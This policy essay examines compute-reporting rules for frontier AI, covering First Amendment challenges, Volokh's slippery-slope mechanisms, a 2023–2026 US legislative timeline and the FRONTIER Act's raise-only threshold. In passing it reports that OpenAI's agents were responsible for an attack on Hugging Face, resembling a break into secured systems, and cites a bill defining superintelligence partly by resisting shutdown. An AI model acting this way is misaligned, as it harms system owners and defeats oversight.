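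Keeping reports confidential may weaken the objection that they are compelled speech. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment manager's claim that filing its holdings with the Securities and Exchange Commission was compelled speech, partly because the Commission was the only audience. BIS would also have kept its AI survey confidential, unless the president decided that secrecy would harm the national defence. But the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that businesses assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful content, even though those assessments would have gone only to the Attorney General. The summaries of internal-use risk that large AI developers file with the states could therefore be open to challenge even if nobody publishes them.

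Requirements to publish assessments of catastrophic risk are more vulnerable to legal challenge. Deciding whether a model might help someone kill 50 people requires predictions, and how much risk to accept is a value judgement. California can point out that SB 53, unlike the climate law, concerns the company's own product and lets companies choose their own methods. A state would face less legal risk if it instead asked which tests a company ran and what the results were.

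The complaint that compute reports are worthless could also become a legal argument. Under intermediate scrutiny, a state has to show that a disclosure directly advances its purpose. California had studies linking mandatory reporting of companies' own emissions to cuts of about 7% to 8%. A state defending compute reports would need evidence that officials could do something useful with them, and California's first year of AI filings has produced little. The state might have less trouble with the complaint that Epoch AI already publishes estimates, because the judges rejected the business groups' argument that California could estimate companies' own emissions itself.

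### The case over training data

xAI is already challenging a California law on AI disclosure, though not SB 53. The law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted material. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets without compensation.

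Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they helped people compare AI models, but he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the less demanding *Zauderer* test. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that he also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

xAI's trade-secret claim failed at this stage because it was too general. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without apparent difficulty. A compute total might be a better trade secret, since competitors could use it to work out how efficiently a company trains its models. That is another reason to keep the figure confidential, and to keep the promise afterwards. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses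 trade secrets that a company submitted under a legal guarantee of confidentiality.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, and cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also threaten SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois. The threat is most direct in California, because other appeals courts cover New York and Illinois and don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

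No lawsuit against SB 53 itself has come to light, and the New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January. More challenges are likely. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that in April xAI also sued over a Colorado law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, which it says would compel speech on contentious public issues. The federal government could bring challenges too. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to look for any that might compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment.

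### The position in the EU

The EU's notification duty has a firmer basis because it is written into the AI Act, so the European Commission doesn't have to rely on an older law. The disputes are about scope. A company over the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose the systemic risks the Act covers, and the Commission can reject that argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough. Its guidelines on counting compute and on fine-tuned models aren't binding, so a company that disagrees with them could take the question to the EU's courts. A developer would have good reason to do so if its compute total depends on whether its teacher models are counted.

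## Judging whether reporting leads to wider control

A reporting rule could be cheap, lawful and carefully guarded and still be a mistake if it made a much worse rule more likely later. This slippery-slope argument was the accelerationists' main objection to Executive Order 14110. They worried about what officials would ask for next, and few of them thought that answering the Commerce Department's questions would itself stop anyone from training a model.

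### What critics feared in 2023

On the day Biden signed the order, Thierer warned in the R Street Institute's *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage* of a "death by a thousand cuts", in which companies would need many layers of permission to launch a product. He expected this to happen as agencies gradually turned voluntary guidance into binding rules. The order told many of them to look into AI, and Congress had passed no AI law of its own. The R Street Institute's *Not Much ‘Intelligence’ in Biden’s AI Executive Order, Experts Say* quotes him calling the order "a blueprint for back door computing regulation".

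Most of Thierer's evidence came from other parts of the order, such as its encouragement to the Federal Trade Commission and its plans for government purchasing. He pointed out that developers already ran the safety tests whose results they would have to share. Much of his argument would therefore have applied even without a reporting clause.

Other critics objected to the compute threshold. Earlier that month, Marc Andreessen, who co-founded a16z, had published a manifesto in which, according to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, he blamed regulation for holding back human ingenuity. After the order, his online profile included the slogan "Legalize math", which implied that a threshold on operations was a step towards banning arithmetic. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, objected that the government was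 moving to regulate computing power. The AI researcher Andrew Ng was more concerned about how officials would carry out the later stages.

In *Agustin Lebron on the new AI Executive Order (from my email)*, Lebron (2023) called the order "just a requirement to register, for now", and the last two words express the fear that wider control will follow. But he wasn't pessimistic. He expected the order to speed up AI, partly because OpenAI's smaller competitors would feel free to build anything below the threshold.

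The critics could point to the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 as a precedent. It requires federal agencies to report the likely environmental effects of major projects they plan or approve, but it doesn't require them to choose the cleanest option. Even so, a project can't start until the agency finishes its report, and opponents can sue over what the report leaves out. The longest kind of report took four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018.

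These reports became powerful because projects have to wait for them. Under Executive Order 14110, by contrast, a company could keep training while officials read its answers. But a later rule could add a waiting period with a single sentence, so a critic who accepts a reporting duty still has reason to watch for that change.

### Replies and a concession

Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected these reactions at the time, agreed with the critics that rules often ratchet up, that this has done great harm in other fields, and that it was the right reason to worry about the order. But he thought AI was the wrong field in which to resist regulation on those grounds, because a mistake with a very powerful model could kill everyone. He said the order required only reports, and only from a few giant companies. He also complained that people who raise the same objection to every proposal give no information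 about any particular one.

He had a better reply to critics who wanted the government to regulate the uses of AI rather than the models themselves. He argued that once anyone can download a model, officials can hardly enforce a ban on certain uses without monitoring what people type into every capable system, whereas rules on training affect only the few organisations with enormous computing power. If he is right, blocking compute rules for fear of surveillance could lead to more surveillance.

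But Mowshowitz also conceded the critics' central claim. He agreed with Graham that the order was partly meant to lay the groundwork for regulating computing power, and wrote that the ability to interfere with AI capabilities was ultimately the point. He thought the threshold might have to fall as algorithms improved. In *On the Executive Order*, he told readers to be happy or sad about the order depending on what they wanted the government to do about AI in the next few years. He spoke only for himself, and plenty of people support reporting without wanting a limit on training. Still, defenders can't dismiss the worry that reporting will lead to wider control as paranoid when one of them hopes it will.

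Some of Mowshowitz's readers thought he was too relaxed. One argued that if the rules might expand, opponents should resist before they did, by ignoring the "it's just reports" defence and starting a huge political fight. The same reader noted that people who fear advanced AI also want to act early, before dangerous models exist. Another reader told Mowshowitz that expansion was "a guarantee". That claim was stronger than necessary, and Trump's repeal of the order less than fifteen months later counts against it.

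A third reader thought the order mattered mostly for the terms it defined. A city can easily pass a new fire standard for restaurants because its laws already define a restaurant and its officials already know where the restaurants are. Similarly, once a legal text has defined model weights, compute thresholds and data centres suitable for training, later lawmakers can attach new duties to those terms without having to define them again. This reader thought the accelerationists were wise to be alarmed, given their beliefs.

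### How one rule can make another more likely

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh tried to replace the metaphor with causes that people could check. He defines a slippery slope as any case where a decision you might like materially raises the chance that others will later make a decision you oppose. The second decision doesn't have to be inevitable. Even if someone could draw a clear line between the two decisions, the case still counts if others are unlikely to draw it there.

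Volokh's main example is the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation. He lists six ways this could happen but finds only two fairly plausible: registration makes confiscation easier, and it can give the police legal grounds to search registered owners' homes. Confiscation eventually followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, though he says it is impossible to be sure registration helped cause it.

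A fall in cost can change the outcome of a vote even if nobody's values change. Volokh imagines a town voting on street cameras. Sixty per cent of voters want cameras with face recognition, 20% would accept only basic cameras, and 20% want none. If 30% of the voters in each of the first two groups think that cameras cost too much, basic cameras pass with 56% of the vote, while face recognition would have had only 42%. Once the basic cameras are up, adding face recognition costs little, so it passes with 60%, against the wishes of the voters who wanted only basic cameras and helped to get them installed.

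How much reporting would help a government control compute later depends on what companies report. A list of frontier developers would make licensing their training almost no easier, because there are perhaps 15 of them and most are famous, whereas a government that wanted to confiscate unregistered guns would have to search millions of homes. It would help more if the government already had trained staff, an agreed method of counting operations and a tested legal definition. A registry of chips and their locations would help most, because a government that wanted to stop a training run would know which machines to look for.

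Compute reporting could enable something roughly equivalent to searching registered owners' homes. If Congress later capped the size of training runs, officials could use a company's own filing about a planned run to help persuade a court to stop it. Without the filing, they would first need other evidence that the run was going to happen.

Experience with a first rule can also make people less willing to accept a second. Volokh notes that if a small programme fails completely, voters become more sceptical of a larger one. Support for licensing might therefore fall if officials collect compute reports for years and do nothing with them.

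A law can also change attitudes, because people with little time to study a question may assume that an existing law reflects a sensible judgement. Volokh expects this most when the subject is complex and few people have firm views. Training compute fits that description. Legislators in three states adopted a threshold of 10^26 operations even though, as Hooker complained, no government had explained where the number came from.

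Most people, however, wanted more AI regulation before there was a federal reporting law that could influence them. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey from that year in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

Political momentum depends on legislators' guesses about who is strong. They rarely know how many votes they will lose by taking a position, so they look at who won last time. After the House passed a bill on handgun purchases in 1991, the gun-control movement expected more victories because the National Rifle Association had turned out to be beatable. A reporting law that passes over the industry's objections could make AI companies look beatable too, and encourage donors and activists who had thought the cause was hopeless.

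Volokh therefore defends the rule of thumb that voters should presume against even modest proposals from people who also want much stronger ones. The rule sounds unfair, but a busy voter can apply it, and it fits some of the people in this dispute. For example, Scott Wiener wrote the lighter SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his SB 1047. Wiener is about to enter Congress, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that he wants independently verified safety standards with fines for violations. An opponent of such standards had some reason to distrust SB 53 because Wiener wrote it.

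Even so, a presumption shouldn't settle the matter, because if applied strictly it would rule out any compromise with Wiener, however useful or harmless.

The last of Volokh's routes that seems relevant is a change in who has political power. If registration puts people off buying guns, fewer voters will own one and want to defend gun ownership. Compute reporting probably won't reduce the number of open-source developers in this way as long as a threshold of 10^26 operations excludes nearly all of their models. But it may create new supporters of regulation. The audits in Illinois will provide income for auditing firms, which will then have good reason to lobby against repeal.

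### How much added risk is too much

Suppose that reporting has a net benefit of 1 unit and that a later licensing rule would do 20 units of harm. Reporting then does more harm than good if it raises the chance of licensing by more than 5 percentage points, because 5% of 20 is 1. If licensing already had a 30% chance without reporting, only the increase above 30% counts against reporting.

| Chance of licensing without reporting | Chance with reporting | Value of reporting if licensing costs 20 | Value of reporting if licensing is worth 20 |
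|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| 30% | 33% | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| 30% | 35% | 0 | +2 |
| 30% | 40% | −1 | +3 |

In the last column, licensing is a good rule, so if reporting makes licensing more likely, that is a reason to support reporting. Mowshowitz and Andreessen could therefore agree on every probability and still reach opposite conclusions. In the first row, reporting makes licensing less likely, for example because it satisfies moderate voters who would otherwise demand more.

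The 5-point limit depends on how harmful licensing is assumed to be. If the harm from licensing is only 5 times the benefit of reporting, reporting can raise the chance of licensing by up to 20 points before the expected harm outweighs the benefit. If the harm is 100 times the benefit, the limit is 1 point. Nobody can estimate political probabilities to within a point, so people who think licensing would be a disaster will oppose reporting almost regardless of the evidence.

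If the reports are worthless, people who oppose licensing have no reason to accept any increase in the chance of it. Volokh makes a similar point about guns, that people who doubt registration reduces crime have less reason to tolerate even a small risk of confiscation. The complaint that compute reports give officials no useful information therefore strengthens the slippery-slope argument, and defenders of reporting can't answer that argument without also showing that the reports are useful.

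The calculation so far assumes we know whether licensing is good or bad. Suppose instead that nobody knows yet. There is a 20% chance that future models will be dangerous enough to give licensing a value of 40, and an 80% chance that they won't be and its value will be −20. The expected value of licensing is then −8. If reporting raises the chance of licensing by 10 percentage points in both cases, this reduces the expected value of reporting by 0.8, from 1 to 0.2.

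But useful reports might raise the chance by 30 points if the models are dangerous and by only 5 if they aren't. The average increase is still 10 points, but the slope now adds 1.6, so reporting is worth 2.6. Its value here depends on whether the reports help people tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Test results and accounts of incidents might do that, but a compute total alone probably wouldn't.

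### What has happened since 2023

The US record is short, but it includes several steps on which each side can test its predictions.

| Date | Step | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | First federal duty to report on large training runs |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Stops a stricter state law |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes the executive order | Ends federal reporting |
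| April 2025 | Montana passes a right-to-compute law | Limits what the state may restrict |
| September 2025 | California passes SB 53 | Reporting, much lighter than SB 1047 |
| March 2026 | New York finalises the RAISE Act | Adds registration and an office |
| June 2026 | Trump signs an order on advanced AI | Voluntary oversight, no licences |
| July 2026 | Illinois passes SB 315 | Adds annual audits |
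| July 2026 | Obernolte introduces the FRONTIER Act | Would add federal power to suspend models |
| September 2026 | Sanders and Casar introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Would pause advanced development |
| November 2026 | Trahan reworks the FRONTIER Act | Would leave states free to be stricter |

The first three steps after the order all moved away from wider control. Trump had campaigned on revoking the order, so his election led to the end of federal reporting. Ending it was easier because it rested on an executive order, which a new president can revoke alone. At least one opponent of licensing had tolerated the reports in 2024 for that reason. A reporting duty in a statute would be harder to remove.

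The order's threshold of 10^26 operations remained in use after the order ended. SB 1047, the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act all used it, which supports the view that the order's vocabulary mattered most. But that vocabulary may not have made the later laws any stricter. Without the order's number, some state might have copied the EU's much lower one.

SB 1047 would have required safety plans, audits and the ability to shut a model down. Wiener introduced it three months after the order, but he had announced his plans for such a bill in September 2023, before the order existed, so the order did not prompt it. California legislators tried for wider control before they passed the reporting law, and they settled for reporting when they couldn't get that control.

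Much the same happened in New York. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul's revised version dropped that prohibition and added the new office and the registration duty. This complicates the view that the registry is a first step towards control, because the bargain that created it also removed a restriction on deployment. Volokh acknowledges that blocking a modest rule can sometimes make a stronger one more likely.

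Illinois provides the best evidence for the critics. Its legislators took a framework that California and New York had already tried and added a requirement for independent audits. The bill became law three days before the first recorded actions in the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't have prompted it. Borrowed definitions probably made the law easier to write, and success in two large states probably made it safer to support. But SB 1047 had included audits two years earlier, so the idea predates SB 53.

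Opponents of state laws may have created some of the momentum toward wider control. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and a second attempt at a ban later failed. A legislator wondering whether it was politically safe to regulate AI would have learned more from that vote than from any reporting law.

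State reporting laws influenced the federal proposals. Hendrix cites the law firm DLA Piper's view that the draft Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 appeared to draw on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The overlapping state filings also gave companies a reason to want a single federal law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, quotes no opponent of disclosure and auditing. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that both had support from large developers and safety advocates.

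The FRONTIER Act's safety rules came out of that June draft, which already contained safety plans and audits. The attack on Hugging Face may have improved the bill's chances without having caused it. The bill's introduction in July looks like a response to the attack, and the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) discussed the two together, but the bill's text has a timestamp from the morning of July 22. OpenAI had said only the day before that its agents were responsible, which left too little time to write a bill of that length.

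The changes in November have more to do with the election. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. It cites a Politico report that Trahan may now go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, widen incident reporting, and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

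Volokh suggests that a deal is less likely to build momentum for wider control if both sides win something, because neither then looks stronger. The July bill offered companies relief from state laws in return for federal duties. If Trahan removes most of that relief, legislators will see a clearer defeat for the industry.

Compute reporting seems to have contributed little to the strictest proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Crowell & Moring say the bill would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. It defines superintelligence partly by what a system can do, including speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems and continuing to run when a person tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents had done something close to the second of these in July. The sponsors didn't need a compute threshold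 to describe what they wanted to ban, although officials enforcing a pause would need to know who was training what.

### Pressure for control without a reporting law

A good test of the critics' theory is what happened when there was no federal reporting duty. In 2026 the administration that had revoked the reporting order considered much stronger controls. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes how Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, seemed likely to shift the administration's approach. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Officials also seemed to be considering requiring companies to share their models with the government before release.

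Both ideas met resistance from the technology industry and from others in the White House. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier* recounts that for several days David Sacks, Elon Musk and others appeared to have blocked even the voluntary order that emerged in June. But Hassett's suggestion shows that a capable new model can be enough to put licensing on the agenda, so critics can't rely on stopping reporting requirements to prevent it.

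They also disagree about whether a voluntary system is safer. Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, credited the June order with rejecting licences. But in CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, he worried that officials would choose which models counted as frontier and which companies became "trusted partners". RealClearMarkets' *A Safety-Obsessed White House Threatens AI's American Future* (2026) warns that a voluntary rule often carries an unspoken "comply, or else", and accuses the administration of having already punished Anthropic for not complying.

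If that is right, some critics should prefer a reporting statute with fixed questions, deadlines and penalties. A company can refuse to do more once it has filed the required form, but it may find it hard to refuse anything if it depends on an official's goodwill. Just Security makes the related point that a voluntary order can give both the White House and the industry more power.

Crowell & Moring report that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in November, and one exit poll found that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor for 56% of voters. Critics in 2023 expected federal reporting to lead to federal limits on computing power, but the limits voters have approved came from local elections, where complaints about electricity and land probably mattered more than federal filings.

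None of this measures how much reporting raises the chance of wider control. Volokh decided against detailed case studies because it is generally very hard to tell whether a later law would have passed without the earlier one. The Illinois example suggests that reporting laws have some effect, while those of Mythos and the election suggest that other causes are stronger. An increase of a few percentage points seems plausible, but we can't tell from the record whether it is 2 points or 8. In the calculation above, reporting is worthwhile at 2 points and harmful at 8.

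Three years may also be too short. In 1993, when the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, was dealing with cigarette machines, its vice-chairwoman said there was no "slippery slope" towards a total ban on smoking in public places. Seven years later the commission banned smoking in all public places, including restaurants and bars. She may well have been sincere, but officials can't promise what their successors will do. An assurance that nobody plans to extend a reporting rule is therefore worth much less than a clause that makes the rule hard to extend.

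### A threshold that officials may only raise

The July U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute threshold, the revenue test and the spending test, but not lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons. A change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

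This addresses one version of the slippery-slope argument, because an official couldn't bring university groups and small open-source projects under the law by lowering a threshold. Executive Order 14110 had no such protection. Its thresholds were interim, and the Commerce Department could have replaced them with lower ones.

A fixed threshold will cover more developers each year as computing gets cheaper, and the clause does not prevent this. The Under Secretary would have to consider falling costs when reviewing the threshold, but could conclude that no increase was justified. The bill's spending test limits the effect, because smaller developers above the compute threshold would have to provide only transparency and incident reports.

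The clause also does not limit what covered companies must do. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, review them at least once a year and update them when necessary. These requirements could become much stricter even if the law covered no new companies, so critics who fear a growing burden have at least as much reason to watch them as to watch the threshold.

The counting rules might also let the reporting requirement cover more models without a change to the threshold. The compute total includes any "substantial modification" that a developer makes to an earlier model, and the Under Secretary would write the criteria for that term. Broad criteria might push more models over the threshold. The effect would probably be small, since the bill already counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but Congress could remove the doubt by setting the counting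 method in the statute.

The FRONTIER Act's ban on lowering the threshold could leave some dangerous models uncovered. The bill tells the Under Secretary to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. But if better algorithms let a developer build such a model with 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary couldn't lower the threshold to cover it. LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues that a capable body should regularly update which models a policy covers. The bill provides for regular reviews, but the reviewer can only raise the threshold.

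A later Congress could remove the clause with an ordinary law, since no Congress can bind the next one. It could also keep the clause but lower the number in the definition of a frontier model. Changing 10^26 to 10^25 would mean editing one digit, the kind of easy next step that worried the reader with the restaurant example. The bill hasn't passed, so Trahan could also leave the clause out of her new version.

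Still, passing a law is much harder than issuing a regulation. Both chambers would have to pass it, and Democrats will have 56 senators when most bills need 60 votes to proceed. The president could also veto it. The clause therefore makes expansion slower and more public, which gives opponents time to organise, but doesn't rule it out.

With an expiry date, supporters of the duties would have to get Congress to act to keep them. Under the June draft, the transparency and audit duties would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Under a raise-only clause, the duties would continue if Congress did nothing. Critics who distrust Congress should therefore prefer the expiry date. It might not help them much after a serious incident, though, because legislators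 might then renew the duties in a stronger form.

### Right-to-compute laws

Some opponents of AI regulation want laws that directly protect the use of computers. Montana passed the first right-to-compute law in April 2025. It requires state government restrictions on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, a test close to strict scrutiny. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of mostly conservative state legislators, has since published a model version for other states.

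Reporting rules may also make wider control less likely by provoking opposition. Volokh points out that gun registration might energise gun-rights groups and make them better at fighting broader controls. Similarly, the 2023 order and SB 1047 probably helped persuade people in Montana that computing needed protection, although the order was no longer in force when the state's law passed. A fair estimate of how much reporting raises the chance of licensing has to subtract the effect of this backlash.

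The law probably wouldn't prevent Montana from asking for compute reports, because a company that files one can still use its computers as it likes. It is less certain that the law would allow a ban like New York's on operating without a current disclosure statement. A cap on training would have to pass the law's full test.

Volokh argues that a right like this can make modest regulation easier to pass. If courts would strike down a gun ban, gun owners have less to fear from registration and may stop opposing it. *Slippery Slope June*, Reason magazine's reissue of his article, adds that the Supreme Court held gun confiscation unconstitutional in 2008, but only by five votes to four, so a later court might overrule the decision.

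Montana's law is a much weaker guarantee than a constitutional right. The state legislature can repeal it by an ordinary vote, it doesn't bind Congress or other states, and the largest developers are based elsewhere. New Hampshire legislators have proposed adding a right to compute to their state constitution, which would be harder to undo but still wouldn't bind the federal government.

Congress could put a similar right into the same statute as a federal reporting duty. Opponents of licensing would then get something in return for accepting the duty, and a company could go to court to challenge a cap that officials imposed on it. But a later Congress could repeal the right, and doing so would be no harder than lowering the threshold.
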